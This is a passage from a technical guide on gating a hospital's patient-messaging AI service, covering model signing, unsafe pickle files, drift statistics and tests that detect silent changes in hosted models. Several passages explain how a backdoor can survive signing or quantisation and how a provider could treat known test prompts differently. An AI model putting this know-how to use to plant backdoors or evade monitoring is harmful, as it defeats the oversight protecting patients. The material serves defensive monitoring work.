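A valid signature shows who signed the model and that its files have not changed since, but not that the model behaves safely. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only after a chosen trigger. If somebody inserted one before the developer signed the model, the model will pass every check in this section. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

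Google, which helped develop the signing software, says the guarantee holds only if the developer's training systems are free of intruders. Insiders are also a risk. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, which owns TikTok. CoSAI recommends that developers sign as soon as training ends and again when they publish. Comparing the two manifests would then reveal a change made in between. It would not reveal poisoned training data, because the damage would already be in the weights when the developer first signed.

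Many people run a converted model, a smaller version that a third party has made by rounding the weights. The developer's signature does not cover the new file. The third party could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest one could insert a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. To rule this out, the user would need to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

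Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. None recorded everything their method required, partly because the format has no field for the software environment used to make a file. In a trial on four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the main four-bit files. After the researchers worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact rounding recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary x86 processors.

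So the obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping, which the hospital can avoid by downloading the developer's signed weights, rounding them itself and evaluating the result. This rules out tampering by a third party, but if the original weights contain a backdoor, it may well survive the rounding.

### Safe file formats and scanners

Some malicious model files can cause harm before the model answers any messages. Files in pickle, a format that Python programs use to save data, can contain instructions that run when somebody opens the file. An attacker can use these instructions to steal patient records or install other software, even if the model's weights are harmless.

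The simplest defence is to use a format with no place for such instructions. A safetensors file contains the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, and loading it should not run any code from the file. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation could enforce alongside signature checks. Some models also come with separate program files that the serving software has to run, so the hospital should look for these files, list them in the manifest and review them like any other software.

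If the hospital has to accept a pickle file, it can scan the file before loading it. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and looks for suspicious ones, such as a command to start another program. Scanners that rely on a list of known dangerous commands can miss others, so a clean scan is weaker protection than a safe format.

Hashing weights only after they reach the GPU may be too late for a pickle file, because instructions in the file could already have run. The hospital therefore needs to verify a pickle file's signature and digest on disk before anything loads it.

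Using a safe file format or an ordinary file scanner will not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. The harmful behaviour comes from the values of the weights, so a backdoored model can be a valid safetensors file that contains no code.

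## Detecting drift in the requests the system receives

Patients' messages may have changed since the hospital group evaluated its system in September, and matching digests would not reveal this. The gate therefore needs a measure of that change and a threshold above which it is too large.

### From messages to numbers

The hospital could measure input drift in four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the 560,000 messages from the four weeks before the evaluation. These have to be real messages. The test messages all describe emergencies, so an ordinary day would never match them.
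2. Turn each message into numbers, such as its length or its category.
3. Compare a recent window, such as the last 24 hours, with the baseline.
4. Alert somebody, or stop the service, if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The numbers the monitor tracks determine which changes it can detect. Request lengths are very easy to record. Categories are easier to interpret, and they protect privacy because the monitor doesn't have to keep what patients wrote. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents a monitor that uses only structured descriptions of requests, in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

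A language model can turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models that choose among fixed options, measures how far each new input's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference pool. Another measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses perplexity, among other measures, to estimate how surprising new prompts are relative to old ones.

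All of these conversions lose information. If the hospital puts every question about medicines in one category, a change from questions about vitamins to questions about overdoses doesn't alter each category's share of requests.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify drift by what has changed. Let X be the patient's message and Y the correct answer to whether the patient needs emergency care.

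| Type of shift | What changes | Hospital example | Visible without the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of messages, while the right answer to each message stays the same | More patients over 80 start to use the service | Yes |
| Label shift | How common each correct answer is, while patients with a given condition write as before | Influenza raises the share of patients who need emergency care | Usually, because the mix of messages changes too |
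| Concept shift | The right answer to the same message | A new infection makes a mild fever dangerous in small children | No, unless patients also write differently |

Concept shift is the most worrying kind of shift for the gate. A parent may write "my son has a temperature of 38" both before and after the new infection arrives, so comparing messages cannot reveal that the old reply has become unsafe. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual approach of looking for concept shift in the model's errors, which requires somebody to find out the correct answers.

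Real events rarely fit only one row of the table. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. The pandemic may have had both effects on the patients Michigan's sepsis model scored.

A shift can also be harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model that starts to be used on more young adults. The model was trained on many such patients and their risk is easy to predict, so an alarm is unnecessary. If the patients were instead much older than those in the training data, that would also be a covariate shift, but a dangerous one.

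### The population stability index

The population stability index, which lenders use to check whether their applicants have changed, is a common score for categories:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of recent messages in category $i$, and $q_i$ is that category's share in the baseline. The index is zero if every category has the same share in both.

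| Category | Baseline | Last 24 hours | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medicines | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Symptoms | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.063** |

According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a score below 0.1 is usually taken to mean no substantial change, and a score of 0.25 or more to mean a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for substantial change at 0.2. By either standard, the hospital's score of 0.063 is too low for an alert, even though daily messages about symptoms have risen from 4,000 to 6,000.

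Rare categories are a bigger problem, because the formula multiplies the difference in shares by the logarithm of their ratio, so a rare category contributes little even when it grows fivefold. If messages describing an overdose rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, or from 20 a day to 100, the index is about 0.004 × ln 5, or 0.006, which is far below any alert level.

The hospital should therefore count dangerous categories separately. If overdose messages arrived independently at an average of 20 a day, a day with 40 or more would occur by chance about once in 50 years. An alert at 40 would almost certainly detect the rise to 100 on the first full day. Real daily counts vary more, for example between weekdays and weekends, so the hospital would have to check that threshold against its own records.

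The usual levels also don't account for the number of messages. The 2023 review cites work showing that the level at which a score becomes statistically significant depends on the sample size and the number of categories. If the hospital sorted the 200 messages from one fifteen-minute lease into 20 equally common categories, the index would average about 0.1 with no change at all, and roughly four windows in ten would set off an alert. The index is infinite whenever a category is empty in one of the two periods. With 200 messages, the overdose category would be empty about four times in five. A full day's messages make a better window, and the gate can still recalculate the score every fifteen minutes.

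### Two-sample tests

The index measures the size of a change but not how easily chance could produce it. A two-sample test estimates the probability, called the p-value, of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of messages came from the same distribution. The test raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 1%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits single numbers such as message length. For every possible length, it compares the share of messages up to that length in the two samples and uses the largest gap. The chi-squared test compares counts in categories.

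Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare whole embeddings. It uses a similarity score that is close to 1 for two nearly identical embeddings and close to 0 for two distant ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(B,B) + \bar{k}(R,R) - 2\,\bar{k}(B,R)$$

The first term is the average similarity between pairs of baseline messages, the second is the average between pairs of recent messages, and the last uses pairs with one message from each group. If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To obtain a p-value, the software repeatedly shuffles all the messages into two new groups and counts how often they differ by at least as much as the original groups. The method compares every pair, and one day's 20,000 messages form about 200 million pairs, so the hospital would have to use a sample.

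*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of such tests. The researchers altered two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), by adding noise, rotating or shifting images, removing examples of one class and making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the alteration, the share of images affected and the number of images available to the test, from 10 to 10,000. They tried several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing.

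The best method took the probability that an existing image classifier gave to each class and ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each one, correcting for the number of tests. These simple tests did about as well overall as MMD. The table shows how often the best method detected a shift at the 5% significance level.

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
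| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Changes that affected few images were therefore easy to miss, even with 10,000 examples. Some of the shifts the tests found were harmless. When the researchers trained a classifier on objects seen from one side and ran it on the same objects seen from the other side, the tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier remained accurate.

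Later work has been less favourable to the 2018 winner. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tested several methods on shifts known to make a model less accurate. Their own method, D3M, generates many slightly different versions of a classifier and measures how often they disagree with the original. If the highest rate of disagreement on new data is well above its usual level, it raises an alarm. Detectron, an older method, also uses disagreement, but needs the original training data and has to retrain models while the service runs. The figures show how often each method detected the shift from 50 examples, at the 10% level.

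| Method | Heart-disease records | New CIFAR-10 images | Tumour images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the new CIFAR-10 images, the classifier-output method did barely better than chance. Those images came from an attempt to recreate the original collection, so the difference was subtler than most of the alterations in the 2018 study. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, particularly on the heart records, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

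None of these experiments used patients' messages. D3M, as tested, also requires a model that chooses among fixed classes, so the hospital could apply it to a program that sorts messages by urgency but not directly to the model that writes the drafts.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 1% level gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when nothing has changed. If the hospital tests once an hour, it makes 8,760 checks a year and should expect about 88 false alarms, or one every four days. If it tests at every lease renewal, it should expect about 350 a year. These figures are for one measure, and each extra measure adds the same number.

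With 20,000 messages a day, a test at the 1% level will usually detect a change in the share of appointment requests from 50% to 51%. That change may be real, but it is too small to justify stopping a service. The standard tests also assume that messages are independent, but messages that arrive close together tend to be alike, for instance after a news report about a medicine. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem to future work.

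The hospital could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 1% by running each hourly test at a stricter level, about 1 in 876,000. But Podkopaev and Ramdas show that corrections of this kind make a test less able to detect real changes, because they don't account for the overlap between one check and the next.

*SHIFT-JEV* instead sets its alarm levels by simulation. It generates streams of decisions with no shift and chooses levels at which at most 5% of the streams raise an alarm. The hospital could do something similar by replaying messages from an ordinary month. The result would depend on how ordinary that month was and how long the monitor then runs.

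### Tests that allow continuous checking

Some tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the service, however often someone checks the result. Such a test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that new messages will be unusual compared with the baseline. The odds are fair, so no strategy makes money on average if nothing has changed. In that case, her chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, a result known as Ville's inequality. If she does reach $100, the messages have probably changed.

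Prinster and colleagues use bets of this kind. For each new case, the software calculates roughly what share of the earlier cases were at least as unusual, which gives a number *p* between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every value of *p* is equally likely. The gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where she chooses ε as −1, 0 or 1 before seeing the case. With ε = −1, an unusual message with *p* = 0.02 multiplies her money by 1.48, while an ordinary one with *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If every message suddenly had a *p* of 0.02, she would pass $100 after 12 messages. The full method spreads the money over several strategies, because nobody knows in advance which one will win. The paper's fifth version corrected the underlying theorem by adding a missing assumption, which did not affect the experiments.

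Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms forever makes a test slower to detect drift. Operators can instead choose an average run length, the average number of cases before a false alarm. In one set of experiments, Prinster and colleagues used a run length of 20,000 cases. If the hospital tested every message, that run length would allow a false alarm about once a day. To average one a year, the hospital would need a run length of 7.3 million.

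*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as the same trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting drift. It also warns that the model, its tools and its retrieval sources can drift, not just the requests. A monitor of patients' messages therefore needs to be paired with one that tests the system's answers.

### Responding only to harmful shifts

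A test may correctly detect a change in the requests and stop the service even though the change is harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. In the hospital's case, staff would grade a sample of drafts at the time of the evaluation and calculate an upper bound on the error rate. They would then keep grading a random sample of live drafts, and the software would keep updating a lower bound on the current error rate. If the upper bound at evaluation was 6% and the tolerance was five percentage points, the alarm would go off once the lower bound passed 11%.

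The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, even if the messages keep changing. The method also detects concept shift if the graders know the new correct answers.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at ten percentage points and altered the images in several ways. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. Both results would have been hard to guess from how much the images visibly changed.

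Harmful changes take time to detect, and small ones take longest. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of one detection method is shorter when the shift raises the model's average loss more. Prinster and colleagues compared their betting test with an older one from Podkopaev and Ramdas on three tables of data, allowing each a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. To detect a concept shift, the betting test needed 116 to 190 cases on average, and the older test needed 537 to 803. If hospital staff graded 50 drafts a day, detection would take about two to four days with the betting test and 11 to 16 days with the older one. These are rough guides, because grading a draft differs from predicting a number in a table.

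*WATCH* also adapts to mild covariate shifts. On data from a survey of medical spending, an ordinary betting test raised an alarm after a harmless change in the population, while WATCH adjusted its calculations and did not. A second test, which uses only the inputs, runs alongside it. If both tests detect a change, the cause is probably an extreme covariate shift; if only the main test does, it is probably a concept shift. The gate could record this diagnosis with its refusal, so staff know whether to check for changes in the patients or in the medical guidance.

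Both methods need correct answers, which may be expensive or arrive late. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace them with estimates from a second model, trained to predict where the deployed model will make large errors. Their method raises an alarm if the share of cases with a high predicted error rises too far. The second model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it usually ranks the worst cases above the others.

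On four datasets with simulated shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. The researchers then trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states and tested them on other states and on later years. In this test, the first method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while the simpler one detected 1%. Of the first method's alarms, 2% were false.

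The guarantee against false alarms holds only if cases that wrongly look risky do not become more common. The method also cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the second model receives only the inputs. It predicts the same error for the parent's message about a mild fever after the new infection as before. Any detector without access to correct answers has this limitation, even if it detects other kinds of shift well.

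Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which general medicine patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the comparison methods did so more often. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages. Its accuracy fell, and all the methods detected the change. These results are encouraging for drift from a changing population, but the age shift was artificial and the models predicted deaths from structured records.

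### Thresholds for alerts and for stops

Most of these methods were designed to alert people. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews the methods of Amoukou, Prinster, Nguyen and their colleagues, and finds that none connects detection to a response procedure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital committee could periodically review the alerts. A runtime gate has to act before a committee could review an alert, so its operator has to decide in advance which detection results justify a refusal.

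The threshold for alerts can be low because a false alert takes a nurse only a few minutes to check by reading recent messages, while a missed change may go unnoticed for weeks. A false stop, however, forces staff to write every reply until somebody clears the fault. If the hourly test at the 1% level controlled the gate, it would falsely stop the service about 88 times a year. To average one false stop in ten years, the hospital would have to run the test at a level of about 1 in 88,000.

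The betting test makes it easy to calculate how much delay a higher threshold adds. Suppose the hospital sends an alert when the gambler reaches $20 and stops the service when she reaches $10,000. The chance of ever giving a false alert is then at most 5%, and the chance of a false stop is at most 0.01%. If her money grows at a steady rate, the stop comes after about three times as many messages as the alert. In the example where each message multiplies her money by 1.48, the stop comes after 24 messages and the alert after 8. With weaker evidence, the stop could take three weeks and the alert one, and the service would keep sending drafts until the stop.

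Staff can use that time to find out whether the change is harmful. After an alert, the hospital could grade a sample of recent drafts, starting with replies to the most unusual messages. Rabanser and colleagues tried a similar approach, labelling the examples that looked least like the baseline. They estimated the model's accuracy well with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. If the grades are poor, the hospital should stop the service even though the drift score is still below its stop threshold. If the grades are good but the drift score is high, the hospital has reason to evaluate the system again soon.

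In the census results of Amoukou and colleagues, the method missed half of the harmful shifts, but only 2% of its alarms were false. It would be a poor early warning, but an operator would have good reason to act on its alarms. One detector may not suit both purposes, so the hospital could combine this one with a more sensitive measure that only sends alerts.

### Moving baselines

An operator that receives too many alerts can probably reduce them by comparing each month's messages with the previous month's, because the baseline then moves with the messages. But this also allows a slow change to continue for years without crossing the threshold.

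Suppose that 20% of the hospital's messages come from patients over 75, and that this share rises by two percentage points a month. If each month is compared with the previous one, the stability index never exceeds 0.0025, so the check would pass every time. After a year, however, the share is 44%, and the index against the original baseline is 0.27, which is customarily read as a substantial change.

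Some tests have this problem even if nobody moves the baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the evidence in an ordinary betting test can start to shrink after a shift, because the changed data enter the test's record and become the "new normal". In their simulations, such tests consistently detected sharp changes but often missed gradual ones. Their test avoids this by always comparing the current error rate with the rate at the time of the evaluation.

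The hospital's gate should do the same, because its permission to serve depends on that evaluation. The hospital could include a digest of the baseline data in the signed evaluation statement, so that nobody could replace the baseline without a new signature. It would then set a new baseline only when it re-evaluated the system.

A baseline from August will probably cause alerts every winter, when influenza changes what patients write about. Those alerts are useful the first time, because the hospital has no evidence about how the system handles winter messages. Once it has tested the system on such messages, the hospital can keep a separate winter baseline, which should expire with the evaluation that supports it.

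## Detecting changes in the system's own answers

The hospital group's service may start to answer differently even if patients' messages stay the same. A hardware fault or hidden bug on the group's own servers could cause this while every file still matches the manifest. If the group used a hosted model, the provider could also change the system without changing its name. Customers of hosted models have no files to hash, so testing the answers is often their only check.

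### Comparing answers that vary by chance

The hospital could monitor its service's answers in four steps:

1. Write a fixed set of reference prompts.
2. At the time of the evaluation, send each prompt, several times if necessary, and store the answers as the baseline.
3. Send the same prompts again at intervals, with the same settings.
4. Compare the new answers with the stored ones, using a test that allows for chance.

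The fourth step is the hard one because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software samples tokens at random when the temperature is above zero. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, but the answers can still vary with how requests are batched and which kind of GPU processes them.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries at temperature zero to commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models. The outputs never matched exactly. Requiring identical text would therefore stop services that are working properly, so a gate has to compare distributions of answers, using the kind of two-sample test described for patients' messages.

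### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought the problem to wide attention. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions, at a temperature of 0.1. One of the eight tasks asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version skipped the steps and answered only yes or no.

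The paper's first version reported a larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 numbers, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers were prime. The commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a repeat of the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the commentary argues that GPT-4's behavior had changed but it had not lost any ability. It makes a similar objection to the study's programming task, which failed any answer with extra text around the code, even if the code was correct.

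The 84.0% comes from the revised paper, in which half the numbers were composite, so the March version did much better there than guessing. The results probably disagree because the composites were chosen differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could apparently identify these as composite. The commentary excluded every number with a factor below 30. Without the instruction to think step by step, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so most of the fall came from GPT-4 no longer working through the steps.

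Whether a model's habits or its abilities changed matters less to a customer, because software built on the old behavior can fail either way. If the hospital's software expected a full draft, a four-character answer would be useless, and counting characters would be enough to detect the change. However, the study doesn't show that GPT-4 changed silently under a fixed name, because OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots.

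### Testing hosted models against published weights

If a model is open-weight, a customer can compare a provider's answers with those generated from the developer's released weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test for this purpose. The test uses maximum mean discrepancy and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their tokens or characters match.

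In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. They altered the models by reducing their precision or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. At the 5% significance level, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%), but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

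The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one model. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31, or 35%, differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclose the connection in the paper and state that no provider received the results before publication.

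Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But a large distance doesn't always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them.

Cai and colleagues found the test easier to defeat than these results suggest. When only 20% of the answers came from a version with 8-bit weights, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, even when that version produced every answer. They warn that differences in serving software can make an honest provider fail, so some of the eleven endpoints may have been running Meta's weights unchanged.

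Other checks on the text did no better. Programs trained to tell a model's answers from those of its lower-precision version were right between 49% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores hardly changed either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. All of these checks would almost certainly have missed a fault like Anthropic's misrouting, which at first affected 0.8% of requests.

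### Cheaper and more sensitive checks

An answer's text shows only which tokens the model picked. Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens, and these can show much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. They average each token's log-probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods, using a shuffling test like the one for patients' messages. In their experiments, this method detected a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example.

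Few endpoints allow it, though. Of the 710 that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make the check more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If only two tokens matter, the probability of choosing the first is

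$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where Δ is the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens and *T* is the temperature. With a perfect tie, Δ is zero and *p* is one half. Suppose an update moves the gap to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *p* becomes 50.25%, and a customer would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, *p* becomes 99.995%, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one.

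The researchers find such prompts by sending random short ones three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that produce different first tokens. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then monitor up to five of these prompts, collecting three answers to each per check. If every prompt is an even tie between two tokens and the answers are independent, the probability that an unchanged model gives the same token three times is 1/4 for any one prompt and 1/1,024 for all five.

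The table compares four methods. Costs are calculated from the two papers' figures at GPT-4.1 prices and assume the customer has already stored the reference answers. In the first three rows, a change counts as detected if the method scored at least 0.9 at separating altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the check compares | Access needed | Cost of one check | Smallest change detected |
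|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers to 25 prompts | Text | 16 cents | Half of the weights removed |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | 37 cents | One weight in 16 removed |
| Log-probabilities of one token | Log-probabilities | 0.02 cents | One weight in 1,024 removed |
| First tokens on five near-tied prompts | Text, at temperature zero | 0.03 cents | One step of fine-tuning (score 0.87) |

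The papers also give yearly costs for hourly monitoring, $0.14 for log-probabilities and $2.20 for near-tied prompts, but these figures are not comparable. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting enough data for a comparison takes ten hours, while the $2.20 covers a full check every hour.

All the altered models in these experiments were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Adapter fine-tuning was hard for the first three methods in the table to detect because it changes the model far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

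Both methods have also found apparent changes in live services. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, though rates varied from none at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes occur at random at the average rate, a hosted model has about a 19% chance of changing within the hospital's 90-day limit. Chauvin and colleagues also used near-tied prompts to test 53 endpoints and found 8 lasting changes in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, but the others have no such clear confirmation.

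### How many prompts the hospital needs

Near-tied prompts are meaningless strings, so they can reveal a change but not whether the service has become less safe. For that, the hospital needs prompts that resemble patients' messages. Suppose it writes messages that ask for something the service must refuse, such as a higher dose. In September the service correctly refuses 98% of them, and the hospital wants to notice if the share falls to 95%. The number of answers it needs in each round is approximately

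$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.98 and $p_1$ is 0.95. The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the hospital will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real fall. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842, so

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.0196 + 0.0475)}{0.0009} \approx 461$$

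The hospital therefore needs about 461 answers for the baseline and 461 for each later round. A daily check at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, or roughly one every three years, raises the number of answers needed per round to about 1,150. Detecting a smaller fall, such as from 98% to 97%, would take many more answers, about 3,000 per round even at the 5% level.

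The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that the grading standard stays the same. If another hosted model does the grading, a change in the grader could look like a change in the service. The hospital should collect a larger baseline if it can, because every later check uses it. If the service happened to do unusually well on the day of the baseline, later checks would keep raising false alarms.

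Sending a few prompts many times is a poor substitute for writing more of them. Suppose an update makes the service fail on 3% of message types. If the hospital sent 25 prompts 20 times each, there would be a 47% chance that none of the prompts belonged to an affected type, and repeating them would not lower that chance. With 500 different prompts sent once each, the chance of missing every affected type would be practically zero. Repetition is more useful for near-tied prompts, where the aim is to measure how often each token appears.

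At the same GPT-4.1 prices, if each request used 1,000 tokens of input and 150 of output, one round of 461 prompts would cost about $2.20, enough to pay for a year of hourly checks with near-tied prompts. The hospital could therefore run the near-tied prompts every hour and the refusal test once a week, with an extra refusal test whenever the hourly check raised an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a frequent check that triggers a deeper investigation.

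The hospital still needs the weekly test because the cheap checks cover only the first token of the reply to a short prompt. A provider could shorten answers without changing how they begin. A new filter that blocks some medical questions would probably not affect the reply to the letter "x". The provider could also treat known test prompts differently from other requests.

### What to do after a change

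The answers that trigger an alarm may be better than the old ones, as GPT-3.5's were on prime numbers. The change may also be trivial. In one of the 37 suspected changes from 2025, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text.

The checks cannot show whether a change comes from a new model, a new GPU or a bug, and providers may not explain it. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

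Some newer methods are meant to narrow down the cause. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares answers with fingerprints of known models to estimate which model is responding and what share of requests goes to a substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method meant to flag a substituted model but ignore new settings on the same one. It flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes in how much reasoning the model did. The paper counts those last alarms as unwanted because the method is intended to catch providers that overcharge. The hospital might want those alarms, since reduced reasoning was one of the changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in 2026.

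Whether an alarm should stop the service depends on who runs the model. If the hospital runs it on its own servers, and the digests match and the settings are the same, the answers should not have changed by more than the usual variation. A confirmed alarm therefore suggests a fault, and the gate should stop the service until somebody finds it.

With a hosted model, changes are common and often harmless, so an alarm is better treated as a reason to retest the service immediately. The gate would then stop the service if the share of correct refusals had fallen too far, or if the results had not arrived by a deadline. That deadline depends mostly on how long grading takes. If one person spent a minute grading each of the 461 answers, the test would last nearly eight hours, and the service would produce about 6,400 drafts in the meantime. A grading program could finish in minutes, which would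 make it practical to hold all drafts until the results were in.

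## How the service refuses to run, and what refusal costs

A changed digest, an expired evaluation or a drift alarm stops the service only when a program acts on it. The hospital group can place that program, the gate, at several points between downloading a model and answering a patient. Its position determines what it can check and how long a bad system keeps running.

| Where the gate acts | What triggers it | What it can check | How long a bad system can keep running |
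|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of approved models | Somebody submits a model | Signatures, file formats, scans, evaluation records | No limit |
| Server start | A server starts or restarts | The same, plus that server's files and settings | Until the next restart |
| Release of a decryption key | A server asks for the key to the weights | The same, plus the hardware's signed report | Until the next restart |
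| Each request | A message arrives | The message, and the gate's latest stored result | Seconds after the gate learns of the problem |
| Renewal of a lease | A timer | Everything above except single messages, plus drift | Until the lease lapses |

### From the registry to the running server

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a gate at the registry, which can allow, quarantine or block a model and records every decision. Quarantine is for models with too little evidence to judge. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and comes in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging it in a safer format or obtaining a signature. If the team then opens the model in an isolated environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it. *Attesting LLM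 Pipelines* is a position paper without measured results. The planned measurements are the delay for each model, the number of exceptions and how often the gate stops harmless models.

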